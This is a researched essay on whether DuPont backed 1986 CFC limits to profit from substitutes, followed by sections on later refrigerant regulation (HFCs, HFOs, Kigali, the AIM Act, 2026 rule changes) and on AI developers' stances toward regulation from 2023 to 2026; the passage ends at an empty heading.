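European producers suspected in 1986 that DuPont had found a way to replace CFCs, and this became the standard explanation of its reversal. Dugoua quotes two later versions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had "already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives" before the treaty, and a 2002 New York Times article attributed the treaty's success largely to substitutes that were "readily available".

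If this is right, DuPont gave up little in 1986, and its reversal is a poor guide to what a company with no replacement would do. The argument has three premises:

1. By September 1986 DuPont had workable substitutes for CFCs.
2. It expected to make more money from them than from CFCs once governments limited CFCs.
3. It supported limits because of that expectation.

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a "workable" substitute. Chemists can know about a compound for decades before anyone can make it cheaply, show that it is safe and build equipment that uses it.

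### The case for the profit motive

Pielke gives the most often cited evidence that substitutes explain the reversal. DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement for Freon in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. It applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives immediately before and after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. In 1988 the head of its Freon division said, "There is an opportunity for a billion-pound market out there." He presumably meant pounds of weight, which would be about half the world's CFC output in 1977. Pielke concludes that it is "no wonder" DuPont came to support regulation.

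The dates weaken this argument, because DuPont already had the compound and the process patent when it fought the EPA's 1980 freeze and then stopped work on substitutes. The patent also covered only one way of making HFC-134a, so a rival could look for another. American patents then lasted 17 years from the date of grant, so more than half the term of a patent granted in 1980 would have passed before DuPont expected to sell the product.

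The rest of Pielke's evidence dates from after DuPont's reversal, some of it from close to the signing a year later. By 1988 the treaty had created the market that the Freon division's head was talking about. The same problem affects a remark that the campaign paper *Du Pont* attributes to Glas, that when 70% of a $3 billion business "is about to be regulated out of existence, there is a tremendous market potential". The quotation is undated, but Glas can hardly have said this in September 1986, when DuPont was asking for a limit that would have left its existing sales alone.

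Maxwell and Briscoe make a better case, partly because they claim less. They attribute DuPont's decision to its belief that it could gain a competitive advantage in substitutes. In their account, the company was good at developing chemicals, had made "limited" progress on substitutes, and could expect higher margins on specialty products. They also say that the replacements DuPont's scientists had identified by the late 1970s all proved too toxic or too costly. On this account, DuPont could have changed its position without a breakthrough, as long as it believed it would be better than its rivals at the difficult work of developing substitutes.

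DuPont may plausibly have changed its position because it expected to profit from substitutes, and this explanation is consistent with almost everything the company did after 1987. The evidence for 1986 is weaker. Maxwell and Briscoe talked to DuPont officials, who maintained that they had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe cite no forecast or internal memo from that year showing what the company expected to earn, and they inferred the motive largely from the structure of the market. The fact that DuPont stood to gain is only indirect evidence that it changed its position for that reason.

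### Parson's objection

Parson, whose history of the negotiations gives the most detailed account of the industry's research, rejects this story entirely. In his reply in Grist, he calls it one of half a dozen things "everyone knows" about the ozone case that are wrong.

Parson agrees that the compounds were known. As soon as CFCs came under suspicion in 1974, any competent chemist could list a couple of dozen similar chemicals that would do less harm to ozone, by replacing some or all of the chlorine in a CFC with hydrogen. Over the next few years, laboratories at DuPont, ICI, Allied and Atochem confirmed that they could synthesize these compounds and measured properties such as vapor pressure, which determines whether a refrigerant will work in a given machine.

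In 1979 DuPont reported that substitutes were possible in principle, but that every one had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs, and would take ten years of research to develop. Most people concluded that replacing CFCs would be very hard and might fail, as Parson says DuPont intended. When the threat of wider regulation passed, DuPont and the other producers ended their research within a year. Parson dates this to 1979–80, but Dugoua dates it to around 1981, which fits better with the EPA's notice of October 1980.

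The EPA asked DuPont to present what it knew at a workshop in mid-1986. DuPont had done no research in the meantime, so according to Parson it repeated its 1979 message. This time most of the audience took this to mean that producers could probably make some of the compounds work, given several years of effort and a higher price. He credits environmental advocates and EPA officials with some skillful spinning, and thinks the new interpretation helped the negotiations a little.

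Parson says the crucial technical advances began in early 1988, after governments had agreed to cut CFCs by half, and that the threat of the cuts motivated the research. There were many advances, each for a particular chemical in a particular use. DuPont's own estimates fit this chronology. Glas wrote in September 1986 that producers could introduce alternatives in about five years if they had the right incentives. In March 1988, the Los Angeles Times reported that DuPont still hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years. Glas may have meant five years from when the treaty supplied the incentive, but either way DuPont had not finished the work by March 1988. In September 1988, Glas told reporters that the challenge of a phase-out was "overwhelming" and that $135 billion of American equipment depended on CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Taking Steps to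 Protect Endangered Ozone*.

Parson goes too far in two places. He says DuPont gave "exactly the same message" in 1986 as in 1979, but its estimate of the time needed to develop substitutes had fallen from ten years to five without any new research. Perhaps the ten years had been an exaggeration. If so, DuPont knew more in 1979 than it disclosed, and people were right to interpret the message differently in 1986. He also says the industry's endorsement of limits was "not a bit" about alternatives, but Glas closed his statement with a long passage on them, which suggests the company was at least thinking about them.

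Pielke thinks that technology and regulation pushed each other forward, starting well before the treaty. He replied to Parson that if companies had started work in 1986 and shown within three years that substitutes were viable, the ozone problem must have been technologically trivial. But Parson did not claim that they started from nothing, and DuPont spent more than $500 million on alternatives, which suggests the problem was not trivial. Pielke also passed on an email from an anonymous lawyer who had lobbied for a car-parts trade association in 1987. The lawyer recalled that the industry knew before the Senate voted on the treaty that substitutes existed, would cost more and would probably work less well in air conditioners. This memory of 1987 and early 1988 can't be verified, but if accurate, it supports a middle position in which customers thought they could live with the substitutes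 but nobody could yet buy most of them.

### The breakthrough and the patents

Some people believe a stronger version of the story, in which DuPont had secretly solved the problem and the American government pushed the treaty through to give it an advantage over European competitors. Parson traces this to a 1993 article in International Environmental Affairs, which drew on interviews with ICI executives and, he says, repeated their claims uncritically. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an article by Maxwell and Sanford Weiner, on the British response to ozone depletion, that fits his description. By 1997 Maxwell was more cautious. He and Briscoe report that European producers feared a breakthrough, without saying that DuPont had made one.

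ICI's executives may have been sincere, since the Europeans were already suspicious of DuPont in 1986, long before anyone interviewed the executives. But they were not in a position to know whether their story was true, and it was convenient for them because it turned an argument their side had lost, over whether CFCs needed strict limits, into a trade dispute that the Americans had rigged.

The story also fits poorly with what happened next, since the American negotiators pressed for much deeper cuts than DuPont wanted. DuPont didn't have much of a lead, either. In August 1988 its spokeswoman told The Christian Science Monitor that the producers were in "a very hot competitive race". According to Falkner, the trade press that year did not expect any producer to make HFC-134a on a commercial scale before 1993. In 1989 DuPont announced that it would begin by the end of 1990, only several months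 ahead of its British rival ICI. If DuPont had secretly solved the problem by 1986, its lead should have been longer.

Another popular explanation, that DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents on them were running out, is wrong because the patents had expired in the 1940s. By the 1970s four American competitors were making the same compounds. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence on the decision. *Du Pont* quotes a milder version, that the lack of patent protection on the old compounds gave companies an opportunity to market new and more profitable ones. This is true, but it had been true for about four decades, so it explains why CFCs earned low margins but not why DuPont acted in 1986.

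### What DuPont spent on substitutes

DuPont's research budget is some of the best evidence of how seriously it took substitutes, but sources disagree about the figures for the early years. One set of figures comes from a chronology based largely on a Harvard Business School case about the Freon division.

| Period | Spending on substitutes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | $3–4 million a year | Harvard chronology |
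| Late 1970s | $70 million in total, or about $14 million a year | Falkner |
| Early 1980s | Nothing | Harvard chronology |
| Around 1985–86 | $5 million | Harvard chronology |
| 1988 | Over $30 million | Falkner |
| 1989 | Over $45 million | Falkner |

The two figures for the late 1970s are too far apart to reconcile. The lower rate comes to $15–20 million over five years, less than a third of Falkner's total. Inflation does not explain the gap, because American prices only about doubled between the late 1970s and 1988. Falkner relied on chemical trade journals from 1988 and 1989, when DuPont had reason to advertise how long it had been looking for alternatives. His total may also include toxicity tests or work on equipment. The lower figure is probably closer to what DuPont spent on finding and making the compounds, but this is a guess.

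The disagreement matters less than it seems. Even $70 million is about a seventh of what DuPont eventually spent on alternatives, so most of the spending was still to come in 1986. If DuPont instead spent nothing in the early 1980s, it could not have made a breakthrough then.

The sources also differ on how quickly DuPont resumed work on substitutes. Parson says the American companies ramped up their programs "at high intensity" while they were still protesting the treaty. Falkner writes that DuPont decided to revive its research in 1986 and stepped it up after the treaty was signed. According to the Harvard chronology and the study built on it, DuPont's spending on substitutes as a share of CFC sales stayed below half its company-wide average for research spending as a share of sales until 1988. In 1988 the $30 million was about 5% of its CFC sales, whereas $5 million would have been less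 than 1%.

If DuPont had backed limits in 1986 mainly to sell substitutes, it should have been spending heavily on them by then. It seems to have waited to do so until the treaty guaranteed customers. A cautious company might wait for that guarantee even if it hoped to profit, so the low budget does not rule out that motive. But it does suggest that in 1986 substitutes were still only a possible business for DuPont.

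### Patents before and after Montreal

Dugoua tested on a larger scale whether the treaty led to the substitutes or the substitutes led to the treaty. Her study appeared as a working paper in 2023 and in the Review of Economics and Statistics in 2025. Both versions reach the same conclusion, and the figures here come from the working paper.

She began with 14 molecules that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Twelve came from an industry-backed environmental study of December 1988 and the other two from histories of the negotiations. She then searched American patents and scientific articles for every name of each molecule, and dated the patents by application date. She found 3,270 patents that mentioned at least one of the molecules. Before 1987 there were few each year and the number was not rising, but afterwards it climbed steeply.

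Many things could have increased chemical patenting around 1990, so Dugoua needed a comparison. She used hazardous air pollutants, a group of industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that have similar uses but no connection with ozone. From these she picked the 28 whose patenting had followed the most similar path before 1987. If *S* is the average yearly number of patents per substitute and *C* the average per comparison chemical, the effect she wants is

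(*S* after − *S* before) − (*C* after − *C* before).

This removes any change that affected both groups equally. She also controlled for the patents' subjects. She found about 21 extra patents a year for each substitute between 1988 and 1992, a rise of almost 400% on the earlier average of 5.4. For scientific articles she reports a rise of about 500%, although her preferred estimate, 12.6 extra articles a year on an average of 2.2, is closer to 580%.

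These percentages exaggerate the number of new inventions, because nearly 40% of the patents mention more than one of the molecules and so count more than once. Dugoua's second method avoids this by treating all 14 molecules as one. She compared them after 1987 with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other chemicals chosen to match the substitutes' earlier record. The substitutes had 84 more patents and 49 more articles a year than the control, increases of about 135% and 180%.

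Dugoua also looked for signs of a hidden breakthrough. She reasoned that a company keeping an invention secret would have rushed to patent it once the treaty made it valuable, because several rivals working on the same molecules might file first. Patent applications should then have jumped in the months after September 1987. Monthly counts instead rose gradually, and DuPont and Allied filed most of their patents after 1989. Patents mentioning HFC-134a, the compound at the center of Pielke's argument, followed a similar pattern. Companies applied for about one a year before 1987 and about 30 a year from then until 1990.

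However, within weeks of the signing, DuPont and Allied both applied for patents that other inventors went on to cite heavily. Dugoua infers that the two companies probably had a head start on some technologies. This is consistent with Pielke's count of more than 20 DuPont applications around the signing, and with Falkner's report that DuPont had restarted its research the year before. But the patents do not show that DuPont had the technology when it changed its position, a year before the signing.

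The study has two limits that matter for DuPont's case. First, patent counts are a rough measure of research. They barely reflect the millions of dollars DuPont spent on substitutes in the late 1970s, so flat counts before 1987 do not prove that companies were doing no research. Second, the test for hidden technology assumes that companies would want to patent what they had. That is reasonable for a new molecule, which competitors can analyze and copy. It is less certain for a manufacturing process, because a patent would reveal what the company could otherwise keep inside its plant. HFC-134a was an old molecule, so any secret worth keeping would have been about how to make it.

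Dugoua also cannot separate the Protocol's effect from the effects of later events. The rise in patents becomes statistically significant only in 1989, after the Ozone Trends Panel had reported, DuPont had promised to stop making CFCs, and governments had ratified the treaty. Her estimates also include the effects of the stricter amendments of 1990 and 1992. To check whether public alarm was responsible, she looked at six substitutes with only industrial uses and found that patenting rose just as sharply for them. Her study is therefore strong evidence that regulation drove most of the innovation, but weaker evidence about any one company's motives in 1986, which it was not designed to measure.

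### Known, feasible and ready to sell

Pielke and Parson both accept that DuPont had identified the main potential substitutes in the 1970s and that regulation made them worth developing. They disagree mostly about what it means to have a substitute, and whether DuPont had one in 1986 depended on the compound.

| Compound | Main use as a substitute | Position in 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| HCFC-22 | Some refrigeration, air conditioning and foam | In large-scale production |
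| HCFC-142b | Foam | In small-scale production |
| HFC-134a | Refrigerators and car air conditioners | Known, with a patented process but no commercial plant |
| HCFC-123 and HCFC-141b | Foam and large cooling systems | Known, with no commercial experience |

By 1986, nearly all the important substitutes had been known for years. Chemists first patented compounds of this type in the 1930s.

It is harder to say whether substitutes were feasible at an acceptable price. DuPont must have thought they were for refrigeration, because Glas offered a date. But DuPont estimated in its 1979 report that substitutes would cost twice as much as CFCs, and Maxwell and Briscoe cite a figure of five to ten times as much. No one had finished the toxicity tests. DuPont also had no good substitute for cleaning electronics, as the failure of its solvent showed in 1988. Dugoua compares the problem to a cost curve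 that starts low and then rises steeply, because a complete phase-out would need chemicals that nobody had used on a large scale.

Only HCFC-22 and HCFC-142b were ready to sell, and they could not replace most CFCs. HFC-134a needed a factory, safety tests, and changes to the machines that would use it. For example, the mineral oil in existing compressors did not mix properly with HFC-134a, so manufacturers also needed a new oil. Dugoua finds that patents on lubricants became an important part of the work on substitutes only after 1987.

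DuPont therefore had workable substitutes only in the sense that its chemists had good candidates and a rough idea of the cost. It probably hoped to profit from them, though no one has produced a 1986 forecast of such profits. The weakest premise is that this hope caused the reversal. DuPont knew essentially the same things about substitutes in 1980 and 1986 but took opposite positions on regulation. Between those years, CFC production started growing again and a court set a date for the EPA to decide on new rules. Those changes, together with the company's scientific review, explain the timing much better.

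The candidate substitutes still mattered because they reduced what DuPont stood to lose. In the payoff example, a company facing a serious threat of domestic rules can prefer a worldwide limit even if its substitute will barely make money. It would be far less likely to do so with no substitute in prospect, and without the research of the 1970s DuPont might well have kept fighting regulation. The political scientist Karen Litfin, whom Pielke quotes, calls this a chicken-and-egg situation. She writes that there would have been no substitutes without regulation, but that many people thought there could be no regulation "without the promise of substitutes". In September 1986 DuPont could offer little more than a promise, on the condition that someone first give producers a reason to spend money on substitutes.

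## The next refrigerants: HCFCs, HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

The Montreal Protocol gave producers a reason to develop alternatives to CFCs, and by 1993 DuPont had invested more than $500 million in them. Some of the money went into an HFC-134a plant at Corpus Christi, Texas. Two families of chemicals replaced CFCs where customers still wanted a fluorocarbon. HCFCs contain hydrogen and some chlorine, so they destroy less ozone than CFCs do, but governments came to accept them only as a stopgap. HFCs contain no chlorine and do not harm the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases.

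In the dispute over DuPont's motives, it is more believable that the company was pursuing profits from the switch in 1986 if those profits were large and easy to foresee. DuPont did earn some of them, but its customers and later rules reduced them.

### Higher prices, fewer customers

DuPont planned to replace two high-volume chemicals with several specialized ones, each sold in smaller amounts at a higher price. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the higher prices caused little trouble, as expected. Carmakers adopted HFC-134a quickly.

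DuPont underestimated how many customers would stop using fluorocarbons altogether. Demand for CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell faster than it had expected, and electronics firms gave up CFC-113 without waiting for its replacement. An environmental manager at one of these firms explained, "We figured we would be better off moving at our own pace."

Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15% of the uses that once depended on ozone-depleting chemicals had switched to fluorinated substitutes. In the other 85%, users had adopted different technologies, improved containment, or given up the product. DuPont had hoped that HCFCs alone would meet as much as 40% of future CFC demand.

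The difference between those two shares matters a great deal to revenue. If a substitute sells for *m* times the price of CFCs, in a fraction *v* of the old volume, revenue changes by a factor of

*mv*.

DuPont expected *m* to be between 5 and 10. Revenue would then be two to four times its old level if volume fell to 40% of what it had been, and 0.75 to 1.5 times if volume fell to 15%. The comparison is rough, because Andersen and colleagues count uses instead of pounds and include chemicals other than CFCs. Refrigeration and air conditioning, which continued to use fluorocarbons, also kept growing.

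Margins probably improved more than sales did. In 1987 experts working for the EPA estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. If DuPont could charge five to ten times the CFC price, even the lowest price in that range would cover the highest estimated cost. Both figures were forecasts, but they allowed for much more than the 3% DuPont had been earning on CFCs.

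Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) conclude that the large producers gained substantially. The Intercept's *How a DuPont Spinoff Lobbied the EPA* calls the phase-out a boon to DuPont, which became a major supplier of HFCs. Neither source gives a profit figure. DuPont's refrigerant business probably ended up better than it was in 1986, but smaller than the company had planned.

### The tax and the limits on HCFCs

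Maxwell and Briscoe list the windfall profits tax on CFCs, which environmental groups had urged Congress to impose, among the measures that hurt DuPont. The tax reduced what the company could earn on its remaining CFCs, but it also narrowed the price gap between CFCs and the substitutes DuPont wanted its customers to buy.

The limits on HCFCs did more damage to DuPont's plans. Environmental groups proposed banning many of them, and in January 1990 Dwight Bedsole told Congress to be skeptical of claims that other technologies could do the job in the near term. DuPont argued that without HCFCs, refrigeration companies would keep using CFCs longer and release more chlorine, and that even the possibility of regulation would discourage companies from investing in substitutes.

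The argument about investment had some force. Restricting an old product makes research into its replacement more valuable, but restricting the replacement as well reduces that value, and a chemical plant takes years to pay for itself. Congress was not persuaded, and its 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act included an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute at the time. By 1991 DuPont had accepted rules for the most damaging HCFCs, but it still defended compounds such as HCFC-123, which destroys less than 2% as much ozone as CFC-12.

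The Protocol's members added HCFCs to the treaty in 1992 and sped up their phase-out in 2007. Andersen and colleagues credit the 2007 decision to a study of how much warming it would prevent. DuPont and the environmental groups had been allies on ending CFCs, but not on what should replace them.

### HFO-1234yf

HFCs came under pressure for the same reason. Their effect on the climate is usually expressed as a global warming potential, which compares the heat a gas traps with the heat trapped by the same weight of carbon dioxide. The figure is roughly 1,400 for HFC-134a and, according to The Intercept, 3,922 for R-404A, an HFC refrigerant that DuPont developed.

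In 2006 the European Union adopted a directive that barred refrigerants with a global warming potential above 150 from new car models, starting in 2011. The limit ruled out HFC-134a. DuPont and Honeywell, the successor to its old rival Allied, jointly developed and patented a replacement called HFO-1234yf. A double bond between carbon atoms makes its molecules break down quickly in the air, so its warming potential is only about 4.

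In 2015 DuPont spun off its refrigerant business as Chemours, which invested hundreds of millions of dollars in HFOs. Chemours often sells HFOs mixed with HFCs, and these blends warm the planet much more than pure HFOs do. A blend's global warming potential is the average of its ingredients' potentials, weighted by their shares, so two parts HFC-134a to three parts HFO-1234yf would come to about 560. The Intercept lists two Chemours blends at 573 and 1,282.

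HFO-1234yf has other drawbacks. Manufacturers use carbon tetrachloride, a probable carcinogen, to make it. The refrigerant breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water and is very hard to remove.

### Support for Kigali and the American law

In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to add HFCs to the treaty. The Kigali Amendment cuts HFCs by 80–85% by 2047 but does not ban them. EPA (2022) expected a worldwide phase-down on this schedule to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

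The makers of HFOs wanted the United States to ratify the Kigali Amendment. In June 2018 the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, a trade association that DuPont had helped found under another name in 1980, urged President Trump to send the amendment to the Senate. Its members included Chemours, Honeywell and Japan's Daikin. They told him that ratification would give American industry a head start in the global market for next-generation products.

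A letter meant to persuade Trump would stress jobs and competition, so its wording is weak evidence of the companies' motives. Their investments are better evidence because they had already spent the money and stood to lose it if customers kept buying HFCs.

Trump never sent the amendment to the Senate, but in December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which directs the EPA to phase down HFCs. Industry groups, environmentalists and members of both parties backed it, according to Courthouse News' *US Embarks on 85% Slash of Ubiquitous Super-Pollutant*. By 2021, 16 states had proposed their own phase-downs and six had finished their rules, so even a manufacturer with little interest in HFOs had reason to prefer one federal law. The United States ratified the Kigali Amendment in October 2022, according to the EPA.

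Large producers had reason to like two features of the AIM Act. The EPA allocates the right to make or import HFCs based on each company's three highest years of production or imports between 2011 and 2019. Established producers therefore get allowances that become more valuable as the supply of HFCs shrinks, while they also sell the replacements. The act also bans HFC exports after January 1, 2033, to countries without similar limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hydrofluorocarbon Phasedown*. The Montreal Protocol used similar trade restrictions.

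### Mexichem's lawsuit

The EPA had tried to restrict HFCs before Congress gave it specific authority. Section 612 of the Clean Air Act requires manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with safe substitutes from a list the agency maintains. In 2015 the EPA moved some HFCs from the safe list to the prohibited list because of their effect on the climate. This affected companies that had switched to HFCs while the agency considered them safe.

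Mexichem Fluor, which made one of the newly prohibited HFCs, sued. Honeywell and Chemours joined the case on the EPA's side, as did NRDC.

The case depended on the meaning of "replace". The EPA argued that a manufacturer replaces an ozone-depleting chemical every time it uses the substitute, so the agency could intervene at any time. In August 2017 the appeals court in Washington rejected this reading, holding that a company replaces the old chemical only once, when it starts making the product with the new one. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the court said the agency had "tried to jam a square peg" into a round hole. The judges suggested that the EPA might use other laws, including the Toxic Substances Control Act, which DuPont had helped to shape in 1976.

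Mexichem had an ordinary commercial reason to sue, since a limit on HFCs would reduce its sales while its competitors held patents on the leading replacement. It had much less to gain from regulation than ICI did in the late 1980s, when any company with good enough chemists could still compete to make HFC-134a.

### Chemours and the natural refrigerants

Chemours supported limits on HFCs but was less supportive of other ways to replace them. In May 2017 its chief executive, Mark Vergnano, met EPA administrator Scott Pruitt. The company had requested the meeting in a letter seeking swift approval of its HFOs and help protecting its investments, according to records that the Sierra Club, an environmental group, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

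Chemours was particularly concerned about "natural" refrigerants such as propane, isobutane, ammonia and carbon dioxide, which have warming potentials between zero and four. They are unpatented and always cost less than HFOs, although some of the equipment that uses them costs more. In its letter, Chemours accepted that the refrigerants might suit some purposes, but described them as inefficient, expensive to run and dangerous.

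The Intercept calls that description largely incorrect and points out that HFOs are flammable too. Its sources include advocates for natural refrigerants, who also have an interest in the outcome. Ammonia and propane do require precautions, but companies were already using these coolants widely. Swiss law had made carbon dioxide the standard refrigerant in supermarkets, and people in many countries had been buying hydrocarbon refrigerators since the 1990s. In 2018 the EPA allowed more propane and isobutane in household refrigerators, so Chemours did not get everything it wanted.

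Chemours's request resembles DuPont's defense of HCFCs in 1990. In both cases the company wanted governments to restrict the old chemical and warned them that alternatives it did not sell were inadequate. Helena Molin Valdés, who led a climate coalition at UN Environment, attributed the lack of a comparable lobby for natural refrigerants to their much lower profit margins.

### The rules in late 2026

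The AIM Act's limits on total HFC supply remain in force. Companies may produce and consume up to 60% of the baseline each year from 2024 to 2028, 30% from 2029 to 2033, 20% in 2034 and 2035, and 15% from 2036 (EPA 2023). These steps match the Kigali schedule. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the program, leaving in place a ruling in the EPA's favor (Kurt 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*). The agency issued the 2027 allowances on October 1, 2026 (EPA, *HFC Allowances*).

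The Trump administration has instead loosened the rules on which refrigerants companies may use in particular equipment. Under a 2023 rule, new supermarket systems could not use refrigerants with a warming potential above 150 or 300, depending on the system. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), a final rule that took effect on July 27, raises the limit to 1,400 until 2032. Cold storage warehouses may use refrigerants of up to 700 until then. Contractors may also install home air conditioners made or imported before 2025 until stocks run out.

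The EPA estimates that equipment owners will save $976 million through 2050. That figure excludes the forgone benefits of lower HFC emissions, and the agency acknowledges that the rule may raise HFC prices for other users by increasing demand. Because the AIM Act still caps HFC production and imports, other users will have to give up much of the extra supply that supermarkets use.

The higher limits also help sellers of blends. The Chemours blend with a global warming potential of 1,282 exceeded the old supermarket limits but meets the new one, and the blend at 573 meets the limit for warehouses. A maker of HFOs can therefore gain from a weaker rule as well as from a strict one, though this does not show that Chemours asked for the change.

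The EPA has proposed a similar exception to its rules on leaks. Since January 2026, owners of equipment holding 15 pounds or more of HFC refrigerant have had to find and repair leaks, according to the National Law Review. The proposal would exempt the cooling units on trucks and shipping containers, according to the EPA's *Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*.

Many of the companies that had prepared for the 2023 rule objected to the rollback. *EPA’s HFC delay tests Trump’s made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) describes a backlash from American manufacturers. HARDI, which represents distributors of heating and cooling equipment, warned that demand for HFCs would rise just as the law was cutting supply (Contracting Business, *EPA Revises Refrigerant Rules, Ends R-410A Installation Deadline*). It joined other trade groups in challenging the rule in court and called the change "legally flawed, economically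 reckless" (Slone, 2026, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*). Several states also sued, and a federal appeals court received NRDC's *Petition for Review* (2026) on July 20.

The trade groups' lawsuits fit Yandle's prediction that groups defend rules they have made sacrifices for, but their members' investments did not prevent the rollback.

### The two rounds compared

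| | CFCs, 1986–1988 | HFCs, 2016–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading substitute | HFC-134a, with no commercial plant | HFO-1234yf, already on sale for car air conditioners |
| Threat of American rules | A court timetable for an EPA decision | An EPA rule that failed in court in 2017, and a growing number of state rules |
| Rival producers | Europeans suspicious at first, then developing their own substitutes | Honeywell and Daikin in favor of the treaty, Mexichem in court against the EPA's rule |
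| From treaty to American ratification | Less than a year | Six years |

The profit motive explains the second round much better than the first. In the payoff example, a company that expects a large enough gain supports regulation without any threat. When Mexichem won its case, the EPA lost its main tool for restricting HFCs, yet the HFO makers kept pressing for Kigali and then for the AIM Act. DuPont, by contrast, had dropped its research when the threat of American CFC rules faded in the early 1980s. The difference seems to be that the HFO makers had a product ready to sell.

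Some of the threat remained in 2017. State rules were spreading, Europe had already banned HFC-134a in new cars, and foreign governments were ratifying Kigali whether or not the United States did. These pressures make the HFO makers' support less surprising, but they do not explain why Honeywell and Chemours went to court to defend a rule that Mexichem was trying to overturn.

Patents on a substitute also changed how rivals behaved. CFC producers could develop their own substitutes, but patents on HFO-1234yf made that harder, and Mexichem resisted. In 1986, DuPont's European rivals had suspected that it had a secret lead in substitutes. Thirty years later such a lead was real and public, so a rival had a stronger reason to resist.

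The American government did not act faster on the Kigali Amendment than on the Montreal Protocol, even though substitutes were ready and the largest producers openly supported the amendment. The Senate approved the Protocol within six months, while DuPont still insisted that the science did not justify any cut. The Senate did not receive the Kigali Amendment until a new administration submitted it.

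## What AI developers have said and done about binding rules, 2023–2026

The companies that made HFOs campaigned for particular measures, including the Kigali Amendment and the AIM Act. Leading AI developers, the companies whose general-purpose models are at or near the most capable available, have called for regulation in general since 2023, but only some have supported particular bills, and usually the milder ones. A general call commits a company to little. Throughout the early 1980s, DuPont said that any CFC controls should be international, but it did not endorse a particular one.

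The American developers that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI.

### Licensing and SB 1047

In May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he favored creating a federal agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the license of a developer that broke its safety standards. Such a rule would have bound OpenAI tightly, but there was no bill for Altman to support.

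California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that Congress should regulate the most advanced models, and Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic first asked for changes. After legislators made many of them, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Elon Musk said California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

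OpenAI's objection was consistent with Altman's request for a federal agency. But Congress was not close to creating one, so in practice the company was choosing no binding rule over a state rule.

### SB 53 and the European code

A narrower California bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. According to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the company thought developers should be open about how they manage catastrophic risks, and it liked that the law gave developers freedom to choose their safety measures.

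OpenAI was less supportive. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California to avoid duplicating requirements that Europe and the federal government were already developing. In an accompanying post, OpenAI (2025) warned that some 1,000 state bills could create a patchwork of rules. A year later Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, which is a generous description of a letter asking for harmonization. OpenAI's later support was more definite. Fortune (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company had asked California to add rules to the law, though an expert Fortune consulted questioned the company's motives.

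In Europe the binding rule is the EU's AI Act. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the act. OpenAI says it was the first American AI company to announce it would sign. Anthropic and Google also signed, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. Meta must still comply with the act, but has to prove it another way.

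These endorsements are modest evidence that developers will accept limits, because the laws required little that developers were not already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* adds that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. A company can satisfy a transparency law by publishing a weak framework and following it.

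### Federal override and campaign money

Developers have disagreed most sharply over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption can make regulation stricter or looser, depending on what Congress puts in place of the state rules.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws with no federal safety standard to replace them. Amodei publicly opposed it as too blunt. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December President Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members have included Google and Meta, welcomed the request.

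AI companies, executives and investors funded both sides of the political fight over regulation. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments. It favored a light national framework over state rules and campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, his state's counterpart to SB 53. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own political committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

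Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave as an individual, so his donations do not represent OpenAI's position. They still complicate its record, because OpenAI, like Anthropic, expressed support for the RAISE Act while a committee he had helped finance worked against the bill's sponsor. Someone who wanted national limits and no state ones could defend both actions, but at the time state laws were the only American rules on catastrophic AI risk.

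### The federal proposals of June 2026

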